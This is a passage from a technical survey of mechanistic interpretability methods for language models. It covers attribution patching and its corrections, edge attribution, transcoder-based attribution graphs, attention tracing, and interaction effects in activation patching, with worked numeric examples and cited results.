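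The estimate fails if the function bends between z and z'. For M(x) = min(1, 2x), with a clean value of x = 1 and a corrupted value of x = 0, the true change in M is −1, but the slope at x = 1 is 0, so the estimate is 0.

Kramár and colleagues recommend using the estimates as a filter. A researcher ranks the components by the size of their estimates, then runs activation patching on those at the top. This exposes false positives, which have a large estimate but a small effect. It misses false negatives, such as x in the example, because their estimates are too small to put them near the top of the list.

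### Edges

Edge attribution patching (EAP) applies the same approximation to connections. Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov (2024), in *Have Faith in Faithfulness*, write the score of an edge from component u to component v as

score(u → v) = (z'_u − z_u) · ∇_v L

Here z_u is u's output, L is the metric multiplied by −1, and ∇_v L is the gradient of L with respect to v's input. With this change of sign, the score estimates the edge's noising effect.

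In the small graph from the path patching discussion, b = 2a and Y = 3a − b, and a falls from 1 to 0. Attribution patching on A gives a noising effect of 1. EAP gives 3 for the edge from A to Y and −2 for the edge from A to B, so it separates two effects that largely cancel.

Because the first factor in the score depends only on u and the second only on v, each edge requires just one dot product after the three passes. Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, scored all 32,491 edges of GPT-2 small on 100 examples in 1.6 seconds on a single GPU. In larger models, or when the components are individual neurons, the dot products become the largest part of the computation, because the number of pairs grows with the square of the number of components.

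EAP also gives zero wherever the gradient is zero. Hanna and colleagues address this with EAP-IG, which borrows the averaging from integrated gradients. If e and e' are the token embeddings of the clean and corrupted inputs, then

score(u → v) = (z'_u − z_u) · (1/m) Σ_k ∇_v L(e' + (k/m)(e − e')), for k = 1 to m

The network runs m times on blends of the two inputs, and Hanna and colleagues found that m = 5 was enough. For min(1, 2x), the slopes at 0.2, 0.4, 0.6, 0.8 and 1 are 2, 2, 0, 0 and 0. The estimated noising effect is their average, 0.8, and the true value is 1.

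Averaging also allows the loss to be the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the patched and normal outputs. This divergence is at its minimum of zero on the unpatched clean run, so its gradient there is zero and EAP would score every edge at zero, but the gradient is nonzero on the blended inputs.

But EAP-IG is not simply a more accurate estimate of activation patching. Blending the embeddings moves every component at once, while activation patching moves one and leaves the others clean. With exact integration, EAP-IG gives both inputs 1/2 on all three test functions, as integrated gradients does. For OR this may even help, since a researcher who keeps only high-scoring edges would otherwise discard both inputs. (With only five points, the scores are 0.4 for OR and 0.6 for AND, but that difference comes from the coarse sum.)

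Hanna and colleagues compared circuits built from the two kinds of score on six tasks in GPT-2 small. They corrupted every edge outside a circuit and measured how much of the model's performance remained, where 1 means all of it. EAP-IG circuits scored higher than EAP circuits, by about 0.1 for small circuits on completing year ranges and by at least 0.2 on matching capitals to countries. On subject–verb agreement, EAP's circuits failed completely until they had 1,000 edges. EAP had scored the essential edge from the embeddings to the first MLP too low, and had also included many heads without including any edge into them.

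On the indirect object task, both methods levelled off at about 0.6, while circuits built from activation patching soon exceeded 0.8. EAP-IG did not fall short in this way when the loss was the divergence instead of the logit difference, so the choice of loss can matter as much as the choice of gradient.

### Saturated attention

Kramár and colleagues found two causes of false negatives in attribution patching. One is saturation, especially in the softmax of attention heads.

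Suppose a head puts 0.99 of its attention on one word, and patching the word's key lowers its attention score by 6. The attention weight falls to 0.20, a change of −0.79. The softmax's slope at 0.99 is about 0.01, so the linear estimate of the change is −0.06. The estimated effect on the metric is then 13 times too small, even if everything after the softmax is linear.

The repair is to recompute the softmax exactly and to use the gradient only from there on. For a patched query or key, the new estimate is

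Δ ≈ Σ_j (a_j after patching − a_j before) · ∂M/∂a_j

where a_j is the attention weight on position j. (For a key, the estimate also adds up the results for all the queries that read it.) In the example, the estimated change in the weight is now exactly −0.79.

Patching one key changes only one score per query, and the softmax rescales that query's other weights by the same factor. Kramár and colleagues use this to reduce the number of operations for all T keys to order T², from the order T³ needed to recompute every weight separately for each key, so repairing the estimates for all queries and keys takes less computation than two forward passes.

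### Cancellation and GradDrop

The other kind of false negative occurs when a component's direct and indirect effects nearly cancel. Suppose corrupting a component lowers the metric by 10 directly and raises it by 9 through a later layer, for a true change of −1. If the linear approximation estimates the indirect effect as 9.9, which is 10% too high, the estimated total is −0.1, a tenth of its true size.

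Kramár and colleagues' remedy, GradDrop, repeats the backward pass once for each of the L layers and sets the gradient through that layer's output to zero. Since the gradient is a sum over paths, this deletes the terms of all paths through the layer. The score is

score = (1/(L − 1)) Σ_ℓ |estimate with layer ℓ dropped|

The divisor is L − 1 because dropping the component's own layer always gives zero.

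In a 12-layer network, dropping the later layer in the example leaves an estimate of −10, and dropping any of the ten unrelated layers leaves −0.1. The score is (10 + 10 × 0.1)/11 = 1. It matches the size of the true effect only by coincidence, since in a 36-layer network it would be about 0.38. That is still nearly four times the size of the plain estimate, which may be enough for a researcher to notice the component.

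GradDrop requires L extra backward passes, and its scores have no sign. It is also less useful for edges, because scoring edges separately already reveals opposing effects.

### Results on Pythia-12B

Kramár and colleagues call attribution patching with both repairs AtP*. They tested it on Pythia models with up to 12 billion parameters. One prompt pair was about which country a city is in, with Barcelona in the clean prompt and Beijing in the corrupted one. Another used an indirect object sentence. For each method, they counted the forward passes needed to find the components with the largest true effects, including the passes used to confirm each one.

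Plain attribution patching took less compute than every alternative tested, including patching components in random order and patching them in groups. The repairs reduced false negatives. Recomputing the softmax produced most of the improvement for attention on the Barcelona prompt. GradDrop greatly improved the ranks of the most important neurons that the plain estimate had missed.

The three neurons whose estimates improved most with GradDrop had ratios of direct to total effect of 5.35, 12.2 and 0. A ratio far above 1 means that other routes cancelled most of the direct effect, as in the example. The neuron with a ratio of 0 had no direct effect, so its error must have had a different cause, perhaps two indirect routes cancelling each other.

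Attribution patching was only somewhat less effective on two unrelated pieces of text, so it does not seem to need carefully matched prompts. Averaging over 100 or more prompt pairs made GradDrop less useful, because effects that cancel on one prompt often don't cancel on another. Kramár and colleagues therefore recommend AtP* for single prompt pairs. For averages over many pairs, they recommend only the softmax repair for attention and plain attribution patching for neurons.

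These experiments tested how well the estimates rank components, not how close they are to the true effects. AtP* also did notably worse on the indirect object task when the true effects came from denoising, and Kramár and colleagues could not satisfactorily explain why. They check for remaining false negatives by patching random subsets of the low-ranked components.

Larger components are also harder to approximate. Patching one neuron barely changes the residual stream, but patching a whole layer can change its direction a lot, and layer normalisation is then far from linear. Nanda suggested holding the normalisation's scale fixed in the backward pass. In a simplified analysis by Kramár and colleagues, this improved the estimate when the clean and patched vectors had similar lengths but different directions, and often made it worse when the vectors were close together.

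### Second-order corrections

Zhang and Wang add the next term of the Taylor expansion. With δ = z' − z,

Δ = δ · ∇M + ½ δᵀHδ + remainder

H is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the metric with respect to the component's activation. The term with H measures how much the slope changes in the direction of the patch. For M(x) = x² with x moving from 1 to 0, the first-order estimate is −2, the correction is +1, and their sum is the true change of −1.

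The product Hδ can be computed without building H. The dot product of the gradient with δ is a single number, and differentiating that number gives Hδ. On Pythia-410M, this took 2.8 times as long as attribution patching.

For min(1, 2x) at x = 1, however, the second derivative is zero too, so the correction changes nothing. Only estimates taken along the way can detect the bend at x = 1/2. Zhang and Wang's multi-step version divides the patch into K equal steps and adds up the first- and second-order terms at the start of each:

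Δ ≈ Σ_k [∇M(z_k) · δ/K + δᵀH(z_k)δ/(2K²)], with z_k = z + (k − 1)δ/K, for k = 1 to K

With five steps, the slopes at 1, 0.8, 0.6, 0.4 and 0.2 are 0, 0, 0, 2 and 2. Each step is −0.2, so the estimate is −0.8. If M is smooth enough, the bound on the remainder shrinks with K². (A function with a sharp corner, like this one, doesn't meet that condition.)

The saturated attention weight is smooth, and a single correction does help there. It moves the estimate from −0.06 to −0.23, and five steps give −0.82. The true change is −0.79.

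Zhang and Wang also use the second-order term as a warning. Their reliability score is its size relative to the first-order estimate:

R = |δᵀHδ| / (2 |δ · ∇M|)

For the attention weight, R is about 2.9, so the omitted term is almost three times as large as the estimate. On Pythia-410M, a threshold of 0.3 flagged 40% of the heads and neurons tested. It caught 89% of those with an error above 50%, but only 36% of the flagged components had an error that large. The score is therefore better for deciding where to use more computation than for identifying which estimates are wrong. On the indirect object task in GPT-2, correcting only the components with R of at least 0.1 achieved 97% of the improvement with 28% of the computation.

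Attribution patching underestimates the effect of head 4.11 in GPT-2, for example. Wang and colleagues had included this head in the indirect object circuit, and it has the seventh-largest effect in activation patching, 0.765. Attribution patching estimates the effect at 0.174 and ranks it 27th. The head's R of 1.32 indicates the error, and one correction raises the estimate to 0.404 and the rank to 12th.

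### Where the curvature comes from

Most of the error in attribution patching seems to come from the later layers, which transform the patched activation on its way to the output, rather than from the nonlinearity at the component itself, such as a neuron's activation function. Zhang and Wang compared the curvature of that nonlinearity with the curvature of the whole metric. In three families of models, the metric's curvature was 2 to 66 times as large, and the correlation between the two was only 0.04. When they used the nonlinearity's curvature to correct the estimate, the error exceeded 750%, which was worse than with no correction.

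Zhang and Wang conclude that local repairs such as AtP* are incomplete. The curvature comparison alone doesn't show this, because recomputing a softmax is exact and uses no second derivatives. In a direct comparison on Pythia-410M's heads, the error was 4.4% for attribution patching, 2.9% for AtP* and 1.0% for the second-order correction. But that test patched head outputs, while AtP*'s softmax repair applies only to queries and keys. Zhang and Wang also had to reimplement AtP*, and their description of GradDrop differs from the original. The comparison therefore supports the second-order correction but is only weak evidence against AtP*.

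### Results by model

Zhang and Wang mainly measure the average error on the five heads with the largest true effects, as a percentage of the range of true effects. The factual tasks test recall of a fact and replace one token with a random one, while the indirect object identification (IOI) task swaps names.

| Model and task | Attribution patching | One correction | Five steps | Integrated gradients, ten steps |
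|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, IOI | 18.1 | 12.0 | 3.0 | 3.3 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, IOI | 14.8 | 5.7 | 2.9 | 3.2 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, IOI | 19.8 | 8.4 | 3.5 | – |
| Pythia-410M, IOI | 22.3 | 47.5 | 18.0 | 17.3 |
| Gemma-2-2B, factual | 51.7 | 43.2 | 40.7 | 40.6 |
| Pythia-410M, factual | 68.7 | 65.6 | 64.4 | 63.9 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, factual | 53.2 | 50.5 | 48.7 | – |
| Gemma-2-9B, factual | 60.8 | 57.0 | 56.9 | – |

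Unlike EAP-IG, the integrated gradients in the last column follow a separate path for each head and leave all other heads clean. They estimate the same quantity as activation patching but take a lot of compute. Llama-3.1-8B has 1,024 heads, so ten steps per head take 10,240 backward passes per prompt and about 25 GPU-days for one task.

On the indirect object task, five steps removed most of the error in three of the four models. The exception was Pythia-410M, where the patch was so large that a single correction overshot and more than doubled the error.

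The factual tasks are more troubling, because the estimates for the five most important heads still have errors of 40 to 65% after five steps. Ten-step integrated gradients have almost the same errors, although in theory they should approach the true effects as the number of steps grows. On the indirect object task with Pythia-410M, integrated gradients did slightly worse with 35 steps than with ten. Something other than curvature along the path may therefore be causing the errors, and Zhang and Wang don't explain what.

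Most heads have much smaller errors. In four models, the median error over all heads was 4 to 7% before correction and about 1% after. Patching a neuron's input gave median errors of 33 to 35%, which the correction reduced to between 12 and 16%. Patching a neuron's output gave errors of 4 to 6%, because the activation function had already been applied, and the correction hardly changed them.

### Other backward passes and a few exact measurements

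Relevance patching (*RelP*; Rezaei Jafari, Eberle and colleagues, 2025) keeps the three passes of attribution patching but replaces the gradient with coefficients from layer-wise relevance propagation. It treats several quantities as constants in the backward pass, including attention weights and the scale of layer normalisation. For an activation function g, the coefficient is g(x)/x instead of the slope at x.

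For min(1, 2x) at x = 1, this rule gives a coefficient of 1 and an estimate of −1. The estimate is correct only because the corrupted value is 0. If the corrupted value were 1/2, the estimate would be −1/2, but the true effect would be 0 because the function is constant between 1/2 and 1.

Rezaei Jafari and colleagues compared attribution patching and RelP with activation patching on 100 pairs of indirect object sentences in eight models. RelP agreed more closely with activation patching, especially for MLP outputs and the residual stream, which are large components for which a linear approximation is least reliable. For the MLP outputs of GPT-2 Large, attribution patching had a correlation of 0.006 with activation patching, while RelP had a correlation of 0.956.

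Holding attention weights constant also has a drawback. The S-inhibition heads work by changing where the name movers attend, and RelP's backward pass blocks that path. Kramár and colleagues' softmax repair keeps the path and estimates effects on attention weights more accurately. A researcher who wants to know why a head attends to a particular word would probably do better with the softmax repair.

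Guided-AP uses exact measurements of some components to correct the estimates for the rest. Zhang, Zheng and Wang (2026), in *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements*, found that the errors of many components have the same sign on a single prompt. Their method runs activation patching on a small sample that includes components with large and small estimates, and adds the sample's median error to the estimate for every unmeasured component. It uses the rest of the budget to measure the components with the largest estimates.

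With 256 measurements per layer on the neurons of Gemma-2-9B, this lowered the average error by 17 to 26% compared with using the same computation to measure only the neurons with the largest estimates. The errors also recur from prompt to prompt, so measurements on earlier prompts can correct estimates of a component's average effect on later ones. On factual completion, this reduced the error in these averages by 75 to 79%. But the initial measurements take a lot of computation, and Zhang and colleagues project that the correction saves computation overall only when an analysis covers enough prompts, which can mean a few thousand or more.

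### Joint effects

Even exact estimates of single-component effects do not give the effect of patching several components together. Suppose M = x1x2 and both inputs fall from 1 to 0. As with AND, patching either one changes M by −1, and so does patching both. Attribution patching estimates the two single effects exactly, but they add up to −2.

The missing +1 is the cross term δ1 H12 δ2, where H12 is the second derivative with respect to x1 and x2. Zhang and Wang don't measure such terms because the number of pairs grows with the square of the number of components. Zhang and colleagues also caution that accurate estimates of single-component effects don't imply that a circuit is faithful when many components change together.

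Cross terms may also affect the single-component corrections. To save computation on large models, Zhang and Wang describe computing Hδ once for all components and then extracting each component's part. For x1x2, this adds ½ δ1 H12 δ2 = 1/2 to each estimate, changing both from −1 to −1/2. The estimates now sum to the correct effect of patching both inputs, but neither equals the effect of patching one input alone.

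## Attribution graphs built on replacement models

Patching and its gradient estimates score a network's built-in components, such as attention heads and neurons. These scores are hard to interpret when a component has several functions. Many neurons, for example, respond to several unrelated concepts. A leading explanation is superposition, in which a network represents more concepts than it has neurons and so has to spread each one over several neurons.

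Suppose two neurons represent three concepts, with activations of (1, 0) for A, (0, 1) for B and (1, 1) for C. The first neuron is active for both A and C, so its attribution score doesn't show which of them affected the output. When a text is about C, the attribution for that one concept is split between two neurons. This encoding works only if A and B rarely occur together, since together they produce the same activations as C. Attention heads can have a similar problem, because one head may do unrelated things in different texts.

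### Features and transcoders

Researchers therefore look for features, which are directions in activation space that each stand for one recognisable property. A common tool is the sparse autoencoder, a small network that rebuilds an activation vector as a weighted sum of learned directions. Its training penalises reconstruction errors and the use of many directions at once. Šekrst and Geld (2026) point out in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* that nothing in this training rewards readability. A person or a language model has to label each feature afterwards, usually by looking at the texts that activate it most.

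A sparse autoencoder decomposes activations but not the computation that produced them. A transcoder instead learns to imitate an MLP. It takes the MLP's input h and predicts its output m:

z = σ(W_enc h + b_enc)

m ≈ W_dec z + b_dec

The function σ sets most of the feature activations z to zero. Each feature has an encoder vector, which determines what activates it, and a decoder vector, which it adds to the output in proportion to its activation. *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits* (2024) tested transcoders on language models with up to 1.4 billion parameters and found them at least as sparse, faithful and interpretable as sparse autoencoders.

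### Circuit tracing

In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) used transcoders to build attribution graphs, which show how the features active on one prompt contribute to each other and to the output. They studied an 18-layer research model and Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model from Anthropic.

The first step is to train a cross-layer transcoder. Its features read the residual stream at one layer but can write to the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones. If a_k holds the activations of the features that read at layer k, the prediction for the MLP at layer ℓ is

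ŷ_ℓ = Σ_k W_dec(k→ℓ) a_k, for k = 1 to ℓ

Replacing all the MLPs with these predictions gives a replacement model. The largest transcoder for the 18-layer model had 10 million features, of which an average of 88 were active per token, and a reconstruction error of about 11.5%. The largest for Haiku had 30 million features, of which an average of 235 were active per token, and an error of 21.7%.

The second step adapts the replacement model to a single prompt. Ameisen and colleagues freeze the attention weights at their values in the original model, as Elhage and colleagues did, and also freeze the layer normalisation denominators. At every layer and token position, they add an error term equal to the difference between the MLP's true output and the transcoder's prediction. The resulting local replacement model reproduces the original model's output exactly. The error terms guarantee this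 match, so it isn't evidence that the features are right.

The only nonlinearities left are the thresholds inside the features. A feature's preactivation, the number that goes into its threshold, is therefore a linear function of the activations of earlier features. The edge from a source feature s to a target feature t is

A(s→t) = a_s · w(s→t)

where a_s is the source's activation and w(s→t) is the sum over all routes between them through the residual stream and the frozen attention heads. One backward pass per target, which treats the frozen quantities and the MLP outputs as constants, gives all the edges into it. This is gradient times input applied to a linear function, so the scores add up exactly to the target's preactivation.

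The small graph from the discussion of path patching had b = 2a and Y = 3a − b. With a = 1, its edges are:

- A → B: 1 × 2 = 2
- A → Y: 1 × 3 = 3
- B → Y: 2 × (−1) = −2

The edges into Y add up to 1, the value of Y.

The third step measures influence over indirect paths. Ameisen and colleagues take the absolute value of every edge and divide it by the total for all edges into the same node, so that each node's incoming shares sum to 1. If N is the matrix of these shares, the total influence over paths of every length is

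N + N² + N³ + ... = (I − N)⁻¹ − I

In the example, B gets all its input from A, while Y gets 0.6 from A and 0.4 from B. The influence of A on Y is 0.6 + 1 × 0.4 = 1, and the influence of B is 0.4. Taking absolute values hides that the route through B opposes the direct one, although the signs are still visible on the separate edges.

The last step prunes the graph, which can have millions of edges even for a short prompt. By default, the algorithm keeps the nodes that account for about 80% of the influence on the output, then the edges that account for about 98% of the remaining influence. This leaves roughly 10% of the nodes and 0.2% of the edges.

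For example, the 18-layer model completes "The National Digital Analytics Group (N" with "DAG". The pruned graph has three main routes, one from each of the words "Digital", "Analytics" and "Group". Each route passes through features that promote the word's first letter, then features that promote "DAG". Even pruned graphs contain many similar features, such as three that respond to "digital" in different contexts. Researchers group these by hand into "supernodes".

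### How well the graphs predict the original model

Ameisen and colleagues first ran the replacement model without error terms or frozen attention, and its most likely next token matched the original model's 50% of the time. They tested only tokens that the original predicted correctly with less than 80% confidence, so the match is probably better on ordinary text. Even so, the mismatch on these harder tokens shows that the replacement model misses much of what the original computes.

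Two scores measure how much of a graph depends on error nodes. The replacement score is the share of influence on the output that starts from the prompt's tokens rather than from error nodes. The completeness score is the share of incoming edges that do not come from error nodes, with each edge weighted by the influence of the node it enters.

Suppose A is a token in the small graph and an error node supplies half of B's input. The influence of A on Y is now 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.8, which is also the replacement score. Completeness is (1 + 0.4 × 0.5)/1.4, or about 0.86, because the half of B's input that doesn't come from the error node still counts.

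Representative graphs for the 18-layer model, built with a cross-layer transcoder, had a replacement score of 0.61 and a completeness score of 0.80. With a separate transcoder for each layer, the scores were 0.37 and 0.78. The average path from a token to the output was also shorter with the cross-layer transcoder, at 2.3 steps compared with 3.7.

These scores describe the replacement model, so Ameisen and colleagues also intervened on the original model. On 20 prompts, they ablated every feature in the graph and measured how the activations of later features changed. The rank correlation between these changes and the influence in the graph was an encouraging 0.72, but they again held attention fixed. The procedure also nearly guarantees that direct effects between features will match the graph, so the test is informative mainly about effects on features further along.

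A broader test compared how the local replacement model and the original model responded to the same perturbation. One layer later, the changes in the two models pointed in similar directions, with a cosine similarity of about 0.8. They diverged over the following layers, more in size than in direction. The graphs therefore seem more reliable for effects a few layers away than for long chains.

Šekrst and Geld discuss an experiment in which Haiku answers a question about the capital of the state containing Dallas. The attribution graph shows "Texas" features leading to "Austin". When the researchers replaced them with "California" features, the original model answered "Sacramento". Šekrst and Geld consider this test the best available standard, because the original model could have failed to change its answer. They add that the manipulated features still belong to the transcoder.

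Birardi and Paulo (2026), in *Automatically Interpreting Attribution Graphs via Probe Prompting*, ran a larger version of this test on Gemma-2-2B without freezing attention. They grouped features automatically by their responses to related prompts, then suppressed the groups for one state and amplified those for another. This produced the second state's capital in 72.8% of 2,450 pairs of states. The success rate was 0.7% with random features from the same layers and 4.2% with features chosen only for high influence in the graph.

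The success rate was lower for some other facts, including 18.9% for the first names of painters. Birardi and Paulo also chose the best of several combinations of groups for each pair, and when the default amplification by a factor of 20 didn't work, they searched for a strength that did. They searched for the right strength in the controls too, so the search doesn't explain the gap. But these choices mean that the experiment shows more about what the features can make the model do than about how much they normally contribute.

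### What the linearity costs

Freezing the attention weights leaves them unexplained, as in the expansion of Elhage and colleagues. Haiku completes "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt" with "Sally". The attribution graph shows a strong edge from the earlier "Sally" to the output, but not why the model attended to that word. For a multiple-choice question about the end of the Second World War, the graph traces the answer "B" to the letter B in the list of options, but not to the fact that option B is 1945. Ameisen and colleagues say this limitation makes some graphs essentially useless.

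Error nodes can also block an explanation, because they affect later features but have no incoming edges. In one case, Haiku refused a malware request written with scrambled spelling and capitals. Nearly all the nodes on the scrambled words were error nodes, so the researchers could not trace the refusal back to anything in the request.

The graphs also leave out inactive features, even when their inactivity matters. Suppose a transcoder computes OR as 1 − max(0, 1 − x1 − x2), with one feature for the max term. At the input (1, 1), this feature is off, so the graph has no path from x1 or x2 to the output. A transcoder could also compute OR as max(0, x1 + x2) − max(0, x1 + x2 − 1). Both features are then active at (1, 1), and each input gets half the influence (leaving constants aside), as it does for AND and SUM. As with LRP, the attribution depends on the formula, which here is the one the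 transcoder learned.

When Haiku answers a question about a known person, for example, features that represent the person suppress a group of "can't answer" features, which would otherwise make the model decline. A graph for a question about Michael Jordan omits the suppressed features. Ameisen and colleagues found these features by comparing such questions with ones about an invented person, "Michael Batkin".

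Each graph also describes only one prompt. The part of the connection between two features that stays the same across prompts is the dot product of the second feature's encoder vector with the sum of the first's decoder vectors at the layers in between. But millions of features share the residual stream, so pairs that are never active together can still have large weights. According to a note on interference weights in Anthropic's Transformer Circuits Thread, helpful and harmful weights occur at every size, so keeping only the largest doesn't solve the problem.

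### Matching outputs by another mechanism

Even a transcoder with no reconstruction error could compute the MLP outputs differently from the original model. Ameisen and colleagues use the term "mechanistic faithfulness" for how closely the two mechanisms agree, and test it by comparing their responses to perturbations.

The cross-layer design makes some mismatches with the original model more likely. Suppose the original model computes u at layer 1 and uses it to compute v at layer 2. A single transcoder feature for u can contribute to both layers' outputs, so the transcoder needs no feature for v. Training favours this shortcut because it penalizes active features, and the graph then shows one step where the model takes two. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* demonstrates this in a toy model that computes Boolean functions by a known route. The transcoder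 turned multi-step circuits into sums of one-step circuits while still matching the model's behaviour.

Something similar may happen in language models. On the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", a graph built from separate transcoders for each layer has a chain of seven Copenhagen features. The cross-layer transcoder reduces this chain to features in the first layer, which makes the graph easier to read. But the separate transcoders also show Copenhagen and Denmark features reinforcing each other from layer to layer, which the cross-layer graph hides. If the original model works that way, the cross-layer graph is wrong about the mechanism.

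Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues, a group from several laboratories that replicated the method, describe another possible mismatch. Other researchers have found evidence that language models represent numbers on a helix and add them with trigonometric operations. Attribution graphs for the same task instead show "lookup table" features for particular combinations of digits. Transcoders are trained to preserve information but not its geometry, so they can split a continuous structure into many separate features.

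In *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026) give a more general reason for caution. They examined 13 openly available transcoders and found many features whose encoder and decoder vectors closely matched those of a single neuron. These features typically accounted for about half of all feature activations in late layers. A transcoder's derivatives agreed with those of the original MLP mainly through these features. The other features also varied between training runs. In a dictionary of a million features, only about 22,000 had a close match in a second dictionary trained with a different random seed.

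They also tested neurons directly and found that keeping only the most active ones and adding a trained linear correction gave predictions closer to the original model's than the transcoders did. This complicates the usual case against neurons, at least for strong activations in late layers. Ameisen and colleagues had found that neurons did much worse, but they did not use such a correction. Transcoders still have an advantage for specific concepts. For 75.6% of the two-word phrases tested, the best-matching transcoder feature responded most strongly to the intended phrase, compared with close to zero for neurons.

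*Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* (2026) describes a possible remedy called Jacobian matching, which adds a training penalty for differences between the transcoder's derivatives and those of the original MLP. Anthropic describes its own discussion of the idea, also in the Transformer Circuits Thread, as very preliminary.

### Tracing attention through pairs of features

Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, extended the graphs to explain attention scores. A score is a product of the residual stream at the query position and at the key position. If each stream is a sum of features, the score expands into a sum over pairs:

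score = Σ_i Σ_j q_i k_j (u_iᵀ W_QK v_j)

Here q_i and k_j are the activations of the query and key features, u_i and v_j are their directions, and W_QK combines the head's query and key matrices. The full sum also has terms for biases and reconstruction errors. Suppose a query feature has activation 2, a key feature has activation 3, and the bracketed interaction between them is 1. The pair then contributes 2 × 3 × 1 = 6. As with AND, removing either feature removes the whole contribution, so the method assigns it to the pair without having to divide it between the two features.

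In the "Aunt Sally" example, the heads that copy "Sally" respond partly to names in general and partly to names of aunts and uncles. Kamath and colleagues checked this by scaling the "name of aunt or uncle" features on "Sally" only in the computation of these heads' attention scores. When they removed the features, Haiku predicted generic names for aunts instead.

In another case, Kamath and colleagues initially hypothesised that Haiku, when asked whether a banana is yellow, first works out the colour of a banana and then compares it with "yellow". They found no clear evidence of this. Instead, some heads attended to "banana" when the stated colour fitted, and others when it didn't. Making the query look more like "red" and less like "yellow" changed the answer from "Yes" to "No".

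The method also records how much each head contributes to each edge. The number of chains of heads between two features grows exponentially with the number of layers, so Kamath and colleagues placed a sparse autoencoder at every layer and drew edges only between neighbouring layers. As a result, edges through MLPs are no longer linear. The expansion also stops before the softmax. A pair that adds 6 to the score at one position has no effect on attention if every other position also gains 6, and researchers still have to find these competing contributions manually.

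ACC++, which Franco, Rohr and colleagues (2026) present in *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models*, includes the softmax and needs no replacement model. It works backwards from a head that attends from one token to another:

1. Split the residual stream into the outputs of earlier components.
2. Split W_QK into pairs of query and key directions by singular value decomposition, a standard way to write a matrix as a sum of simple parts. Each combination of a component and a direction is a candidate signal.
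3. Score each signal with integrated gradients, using the attention weight after the softmax as the output.
4. Remove the highest-scoring signals one at a time until the attention weight falls below a threshold.

The algorithm then repeats these steps for the attention heads that sent the removed signals. Its graphs for the indirect object task in GPT-2 small averaged 85 nodes and 154 edges, compared with 205 and 639 for an earlier version that used a linear approximation of the softmax. Franco and colleagues also had a language model describe the signals, and used a statistical test to check whether the descriptions fitted better than chance. By this test, 63% of signals were interpretable in GPT-2 small, 50% in Pythia-160M and 31% in Gemma-2 2B.

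The graphs show that name mover 9.9 in the indirect object circuit relies on different signals depending on the order of the names, a difference that a single score for the head would hide. If the recipient comes second, as in "Jack and Kelly went to the garden. Jack gave a basketball to", four earlier heads mark "Kelly" as the second item in a pair, and head 9.9 uses that signal. If the recipient comes first, as "Mary" does in the earlier example, head 9.9 uses more general cues about repeated structure.

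ACC++ has the opposite gap from the original attribution graphs. It can identify an MLP as the source of a signal but cannot trace what caused the MLP to produce it. Its threshold for removing signals is also set by a rule of thumb.

### Open replications

Other groups can now build and check attribution graphs. Lindsey and colleagues report that researchers using open tools reproduced many of the original findings in smaller models. In Gemma-2-2B, for example, the question about Dallas activates "Texas" features before features that promote "Austin", but direct paths also run from "Dallas" to "Austin". Lindsey and colleagues also found that in many cases error nodes were too common for researchers to trace the important circuits.

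In *CLT-Forge*, Draye, Palit and colleagues (2026) trained a cross-layer transcoder for Llama-3.2-1B in 17 hours on eight GPUs. They report replacement scores of about 0.8 and completeness scores of about 0.95 on that model and GPT-2. These scores are higher than those for the 18-layer model, but the models and transcoders differ, so the comparison doesn't show that the method has improved.

A replacement model that imitates the original's output more closely does not always produce better graphs. Lindsey and colleagues trained a GPT-2 transcoder further to bring the two models' predictions closer together. The divergence between the predictions fell from 0.33 to 0.20, but the replacement score also fell slightly, from 0.723 to 0.705.

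## When effects do not add: interactions between a component and the rest of the network

Activation patching changes one component while the rest of the network runs on a single input, so the measured effect depends on the state of the network on that input. In a transformer, the residual stream always carries some information around the component to later layers. Vaidvanathan and colleagues call this route the component's bypass. For an attention head, the bypass also includes the other heads in the same layer. Later layers receive the sum of what the component and its bypass supply. If those layers are nonlinear, the effect of changing the component usually depends on the state of the bypass, and vice versa.

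### Four runs

Let Y(m, b) be the metric when the component is in state m and its bypass is in state b, where 1 means clean and 0 means corrupted. Four runs cover every combination:

- Y(1, 1): the clean run
- Y(0, 1): the clean run with the component corrupted
- Y(1, 0): the corrupted run with the component clean
- Y(0, 0): the corrupted run

In this notation, the two patching effects are

noising effect = Y(1, 1) − Y(0, 1)

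denoising effect = Y(1, 0) − Y(0, 0)

Both compare a clean component with a corrupted one, but the bypass is clean in the first and corrupted in the second. Subtracting the second from the first gives the interaction:

interaction = Y(1, 1) − Y(0, 1) − Y(1, 0) + Y(0, 0)

The noising effect therefore equals the denoising effect plus the interaction, whatever the network computes. For x1 in the three test functions, with x2 as its bypass, the values are:

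| | Denoising effect | Noising effect | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| OR | 1 | 0 | −1 |
| AND | 0 | 1 | +1 |
| SUM | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 |

The total change in output is the denoising effect of x1, plus that of x2, plus the interaction. That gives 1 + 1 − 1 for OR, 0 + 0 + 1 for AND, and 1/2 + 1/2 + 0 for SUM. The noising effect of each input includes the whole interaction, so adding the two noising effects counts the interaction twice and gives 2 for AND.

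Vaidvanathan and colleagues take this decomposition from causal mediation analysis, which epidemiologists use to divide a cause's effect among the routes it takes. Epidemiologists call the denoising effect the "pure indirect effect", although it measures the component's contribution only relative to the corrupted input. If a researcher swaps the labels "clean" and "corrupted", the old noising effect, with its sign reversed, becomes the pure indirect effect, and the interaction stays the same. When the two prompts are equally valid sentences with the names swapped, nothing in the network favours one labelling over the other.

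### What makes an interaction large

Suppose we move the network gradually from its corrupted state to its clean state, with the component a fraction s of the way and the bypass a fraction t of the way. Let z' be the residual stream in the corrupted run, at the point where the component writes to it. Let δ_M and δ_B be the full changes in the component and the bypass, and let Ψ be the metric as a function of the stream. The metric along the way is

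g(s, t) = Ψ(z' + s δ_M + t δ_B)

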